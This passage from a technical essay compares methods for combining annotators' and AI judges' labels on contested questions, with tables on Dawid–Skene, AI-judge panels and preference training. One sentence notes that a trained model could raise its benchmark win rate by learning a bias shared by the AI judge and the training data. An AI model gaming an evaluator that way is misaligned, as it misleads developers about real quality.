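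| −0.25 | +0.95 and −1.45 | −0.25 | 22% |
| 0 | +1.2 and −1.2 | −0.5 | 8% |
| +0.5 | +1.7 and −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.7% |

The verdict reverses at B = −0.5, where opponents are about 2.4 times as biased as supporters. People who disagree about the policy can still discuss whether that ratio is plausible. If the gold pairs described earlier gave an estimate of B = 0 ± 0.4, the opposing memo would be better throughout that range, though by only 0.1 log-odds at B = −0.4.

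The range has to come from outside the labels. Ameur and colleagues make the same point about judges with correlated errors. Researchers can't tell from the judges' verdicts how strong the correlation is, so they need a limit from human checks, separate experiments or a range fixed in advance. If they have no such limit, Ameur and colleagues advise them to publish the whole curve and not claim any ranking. A Bayesian developer can express the range as a prior, but should expect the comparisons to leave it unchanged unless there is also prior information about quality. If the prior for B is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the opposing memo has an 84 per cent chance of being better, a figure that depends partly on the prior.

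If the range includes the point where the verdict reverses, comparisons between memos on the same side still don't depend on B, so the developer can use them to train the system to write better arguments. The developer then has to decide on other grounds how often the system should recommend the policy.

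## How the models compare with averaging

Researchers have often tested annotator models against simple averages, but mostly on tasks with little political content, such as matching product listings or grading summaries. Those tests show how well a model can learn annotators' reliability from labels alone, but they are weaker evidence about models that include stance.

The tests also measure success in different ways. Accuracy against gold labels is the share of items whose true label a method infers correctly. Held-out prediction measures how much probability a fitted model gives to labels the researchers kept back. With preference data, researchers often train an AI system on the corrected comparisons and measure its win rate against another system. Only accuracy against gold labels directly measures whether a method recovers quality, but contested advice has no gold labels.

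### Crowdsourced labels

By 2017, benchmarks had shown that the gain from modelling reliability varies greatly between tasks. The Dawid–Skene model beat majority voting by 7 percentage points when annotators judged how relevant documents were to a topic, with about five labels per document. The gain was 4 points for matching product listings, with three labels each, and 3 points for the sentiment of tweets, with 20 labels each. There was no gain for rating how adult a website's content was, with about eight labels each. When annotators scored the strength of an emotion in a text, the plain mean had a smaller error than any of the models.

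Paun and colleagues found a similar spread in 2018, as the share of correctly inferred labels shows.

| Task | Items | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Hierarchical Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a word | 177 | 10 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Order of two events | 462 | 10 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 10 | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Phrase Detectives | 5,892 | 7 | 88% | 94% | 89% |

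The largest gain was on Phrase Detectives, where a few skilled players worked alongside many weak ones. On the two smallest datasets, the models had no room to improve on the vote.

Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that the published tests had favoured the models. Confusion matrices help most when items have three or fewer labels or when many annotators are careless or hostile, but real projects often collect five or more labels from people they have already screened. Across ten datasets, the only method that significantly beat majority voting was their own weighted average. It gives each annotator a weight of roughly one divided by their estimated error rate, and never less than 1. An annotator who seems always wrong therefore still counts as a weak vote for the label they give. This rule wastes the information in a reversed annotator's labels, but it prevents the failure described earlier,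 in which the Dawid–Skene model counted every opponent's approval as an objection.

### Better predictions without better labels

Paun and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted held-out labels. On the task of ordering events, the Dawid–Skene model, which has a confusion matrix for each annotator, gave each held-out label about 38 per cent more probability, on average, than a model with one matrix for all annotators. But with ten labels per item, both models inferred 94 per cent of the true labels correctly.

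The two measures can disagree. On Phrase Detectives, MACE predicted held-out labels less well than the hierarchical Dawid–Skene model but got more of the true labels right (93 per cent compared with 89 per cent). The prediction test left out players with fewer than five labels, so the comparison is not exact.

With stance-dependent error, the gap can be much wider. In the memo example, the two-class model that fits best sorts memos by direction and is right about soundness only half the time. Held-out labels would not reveal the mistake, because they come from the same supporters and opponents and follow the same pattern. The analyst also can't use held-out labels to estimate the size of a shared bias, since every possible size predicts the same labels. Better prediction is good evidence that a model has found a real pattern in the labels, but the analyst needs other evidence that the pattern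 reflects quality.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with several language models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two AI answers. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if each judge kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently.

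| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than the vote on MNLI and closed about a tenth of the gap between the vote and independent voting on AlphaNLI. These are net differences of only 13 and 8 items in 1,000, so both are weak evidence. The gap between the vote and independent voting is far larger. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires gold labels, also barely helped.

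Kohli summarises the dependence between judges as an effective number of votes,

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r],

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9 per cent of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

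Some of this correlation may come from the benchmark. The gold labels for the sentence and explanation tasks are the majority answers of 100 people, so the judges may share a reading of a sentence that differs from the majority's without being wrong. Kohli also controlled for difficulty using only three levels of it, or ten in a further check, and finer differences in difficulty would look like dependence. But RewardBench does not set its correct answers by majority vote, and the correlation there was 0.44.

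Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat less dependence among weaker judges. They made ten judges by giving five openly available models two different prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three newer, more accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4 independent judges, although they came from different companies.

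The effective number of votes measures how precisely a panel estimates an average, not how often its verdict is right. On 400 RewardBench pairs, a vote among the three stronger models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, while a mixed panel of 11 judges, with an effective number of 3.8, was right 91.5 per cent of the time. The mixed panel was more accurate on a second dataset, about the safety of answers, where the stronger models had less of an advantage.

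### How shared errors mislead the Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges agree, so it can do much worse than a majority vote when judges share errors. Suppose five judges label a set of memos, half of which are sound. Three judges are right 80 per cent of the time and err independently. The other two are right 70 per cent of the time and always agree with each other. A majority vote of the five is right about 85 per cent of the time.

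The identical pair agree on every memo, whereas any two of the better judges agree on only 68 per cent. The Dawid–Skene model therefore estimates the pair's accuracy at 100 per cent and the better judges' at 62 per cent, which is how often each of them agrees with the pair. EM reaches this solution even when it starts from the vote shares. The model's verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the vote. A vote that excluded the pair would be right 90 per cent of the time.

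The damage is usually smaller with real judges, as on MNLI, because they are not exact copies of each other. But annotators who share a stance resemble exact copies on every memo that involves that stance.

The pattern of shared errors matters as well as the amount. Hossain and colleagues distinguish mistakes that most judges make together from mistakes concentrated in a smaller group, and no single rule they tested handled both best. For the first pattern, they rank a verdict lower when the judges who support it tend to err together. For the second, they identify the group prone to the mistakes and rank each verdict by how many of its supporters are outside that group. Applied to memos, the second rule would give more credence to a favourable verdict on a memo supporting a policy when the policy's opponents agree with that verdict.

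They also trained a program to choose between these rules, a majority vote and a 75 per cent supermajority, using 100 human-labelled examples from each new dataset. It chose the majority vote on all eight fact-checking datasets.

### Small sets of ratings

With a five-point scale, a confusion matrix has 25 entries per judge, and in a sample of 50 items most of them have almost no data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five parameters per judge. The method places every item on one scale of quality, θ, and sets

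log-odds that judge j gives item i a rating of at least k = a_j × θ_i − c_jk.

The sensitivity a_j measures how closely judge j's ratings follow quality, and the thresholds c_jk account for how strictly or leniently the judge uses the scale. A prior shrinks the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero.

Ahn compared the methods on five AI judges with deliberately mixed abilities. The table gives the rank correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings.

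| Dataset | Items | Plain mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| News summaries | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue responses | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue responses | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

The Dawid–Skene model lost most of its advantage over the mean with only 50 items, and on translations it did worse than the mean. AGORA kept its advantage, but this depended on the choice of judges. Across 30 random panels of five judges, AGORA's average lead over the mean was between 0 and 0.010. On a larger and more balanced pool of 14 judges, AGORA scored 0.577 and the mean scored 0.572.

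Ahn proposes a way to predict whether weighting will help. The analyst calculates each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, weighting tended to improve more on simple averaging when this ratio was higher, with rank correlations of 0.73 for summaries and 0.61 for dialogue.

Stance can make the same statistic misleading. In the memo example with an evenly divided pool, every annotator has the same average correlation with the rest, about 0.12, so the dispersion is zero even though stance affects every label. If 80 per cent of annotators are supporters, their average correlation with the rest is 0.30, while the opponents' is −0.06. The dispersion is then 0.63, compared with 0.29 for Ahn's main panel on the summaries. Such a high value suggests that weighting would help a lot, but weighting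 annotators by agreement would remove the opponents' influence and leave only the supporters, who accept 60 per cent of unsound supporting memos and 40 per cent of sound opposing ones. With enough labels, a plain majority vote in the same pool would be right about all four kinds of memo.

### Preference data

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, brought EM over annotator reliability into the training of language models. They assume that each comparison has a correct answer, the "collective preference", and that annotator k reports it with probability η_k. If the language model being trained currently gives probability p to the annotator's choice being correct, the updated probability is

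w = η_k × p / [η_k × p + (1 − η_k) × (1 − p)].

Training then treats the comparison as a mixture, with weight w on the annotator's choice and 1 − w on the opposite choice. The new η_k is the average of w over annotator k's comparisons. If an annotator has η_k = 0.9 and the model gives their choice a probability of 0.05, then w = 0.32, so the label counts mainly as evidence for the answer the annotator rejected.

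Cao and colleagues added this step to four existing training methods, including DPO, and tested each on two language models. Win rates rose by 0.5 to 7 percentage points on two automatic benchmarks, but the gain depended on the starting value of η. With DPO and the smaller model, the win rate on one benchmark rose from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent when η started at 0.9, but only to about 31 per cent with the three other starting values they tried. An AI judge decided which answers won on that benchmark, so a model could raise its win rate by learning a bias that the judge and the training data share.

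These gains do not show that estimating individual reliability helps. The training data did not record who made each comparison, so Cao and colleagues treated all the comparisons as one annotator's. All annotators therefore shared one η, and the method could only discount choices to which the language model gave a low probability. In a separate test of whether the method can recover individual reliability, they added random errors to copies of a dataset, and the estimates followed the true values closely. Random errors are the easiest kind to detect because they don't favour either side.

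On contested questions, the method can treat a minority's views as mistakes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that structured disagreement is equivalent to noise for an algorithm seeking one shared preference. In the earlier comparison example, a pool with 80 per cent supporters chose the worse, supporting memo 57 per cent of the time. If η were 0.9, the method would infer a collective preference of 58 per cent for that memo. With the same strength of optimisation as before, this correction for random error would strengthen the majority's bias, raising the share of supporting memos after training from 79 to 84 per cent.

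*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) instead adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely each annotator's choice is expected to match their true values, given what they are likely to know. When annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This is encouraging for errors caused by ignorance, but an opponent of congestion charges may know the subject well and still judge a memo supporting them unfairly.

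Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend training the reward model on the majority's choice when several people have judged the same pair, instead of using a more elaborate annotator model. They prove that an answer which beats every other answer in a majority vote then always gets the highest score. The standard Bradley–Terry model, trained on the individual choices, doesn't guarantee this. Suppose every pair has the same number of votes, answer A beats both B and C with 51 per cent, and B beats C with 90 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B has the most votes in total.

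This argument is about respecting the majority, not finding the truth. Using the majority label also makes the balance of the annotator pool more important, because the label does not record how close the vote was. The 57 per cent preference for the worse memo would look the same as a unanimous one.

### The balanced average as a baseline

When a pool of annotators is uneven in stance, almost any correction for stance can beat a majority vote. A fair test of a stance-dependent model must therefore compare it with the balanced average, which uses the recorded stances without estimating any error rates. Neither Gemalmaz and Yin's experiment nor Ferrara and colleagues' work on MultiPref, which identifies its annotators, included this baseline.

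The memo example allows an exact calculation of what the stance model could add. In the log-odds model, changing one label from "unsound" to "sound" raises the log-odds that the memo is sound by 2.54, whoever gave the label. An annotator's bias affects only how many acceptances the model expects. With even prior odds, the model therefore amounts to an ordinary count of votes with an adjustable pass mark. It accepts a memo if the number of "sound" labels is greater than

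0.82 × (annotators on the memo's side) + 0.18 × (annotators on the other side).

If the two groups are the same size, the pass mark is half the annotators, so the stance model gives the same verdicts as a majority vote. The table shows how often each method is right, assuming that the four kinds of memo are equally common, the stance model has the correct error rates, and a coin toss decides ties. In the last row, b is zero, so every annotator accepts 78 per cent of sound memos and 22 per cent of unsound ones.

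| Supporters and opponents on the panel | Effect of stance | Majority vote | Balanced average | Stance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | As in the memo example | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 8 and 2 | As in the memo example | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| 80 and 20 | As in the memo example | 79% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 8 and 2 | None | 97% | 94% | 97% |

On the panel of eight supporters and two opponents, the stance model beats the majority vote by 16 points. A balanced average, which weights the two sides equally, achieves half of that gain. The stance model gains the other half because it doesn't give the two opponents half the total weight. With a hundred annotators in the same proportions, the balanced average does as well as the stance model.

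The stance model doesn't need a very precise estimate of b to achieve this. On the panel of eight and two, any value between about 0.8 and 1.8 gives the same verdicts as the true value of 1.67, and a value of 3 still gives the right verdict 91 per cent of the time. The probabilities attached to the verdicts are much more sensitive to b, as the earlier example of the 6 to 4 vote showed. All these figures assume that the two groups' biases are equal and opposite.

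### When each method should win

These results suggest the following choices for a developer who wants to estimate soundness and has a defensible assumption about shared bias.

| Conditions | Method likely to do best |
|---|---|
| Stance has little effect and annotators are about equally good | Plain average |
| Stance has little effect, annotators differ in skill or care, and each labels many items | A reliability model with partial pooling |
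| Stance has a strong effect and each panel has equal numbers from both sides | Plain average, which is then also the balanced average |
| Stance has a strong effect and panels are uneven, but each item has many labels from both sides | Balanced average |
| Stance has a strong effect, panels are small and uneven, and item direction is known | Stance-dependent model |
| Stance has a strong effect and item direction is unknown | Balanced average, which requires only the annotators' stances |

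The number of labels per annotator matters less for a stance model than for the Dawid–Skene model if the analyst needs only one typical value of b, because every label in the dataset helps to estimate that value. In the memo example, if the true labels were known, 1,000 labels would determine it to within about ±0.17, even with no more than ten from each annotator. Estimating a separate b for each annotator takes far more labels per person and helps little if people on the same side are about equally biased.

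Careless annotators are a harder case. Because the simple stance model gives every label the same weight, it can't discount someone who clicks at random, while the Dawid–Skene model can. The analyst can combine the two by multiplying τ by an ability a_i for each annotator, so that

log-odds that i calls j sound = a_i × τ(true label of j) + b_i × stance_i × direction_j.

An annotator with a_i near zero then has almost no influence. The developer again needs many labels from each person to estimate a_i, and must keep a_i from going negative, or the model could treat one camp's labels as reversed. If each annotator will label only a dozen memos, it is cheaper to recruit equal numbers from both sides, remove people who fail simple attention checks and take the average.
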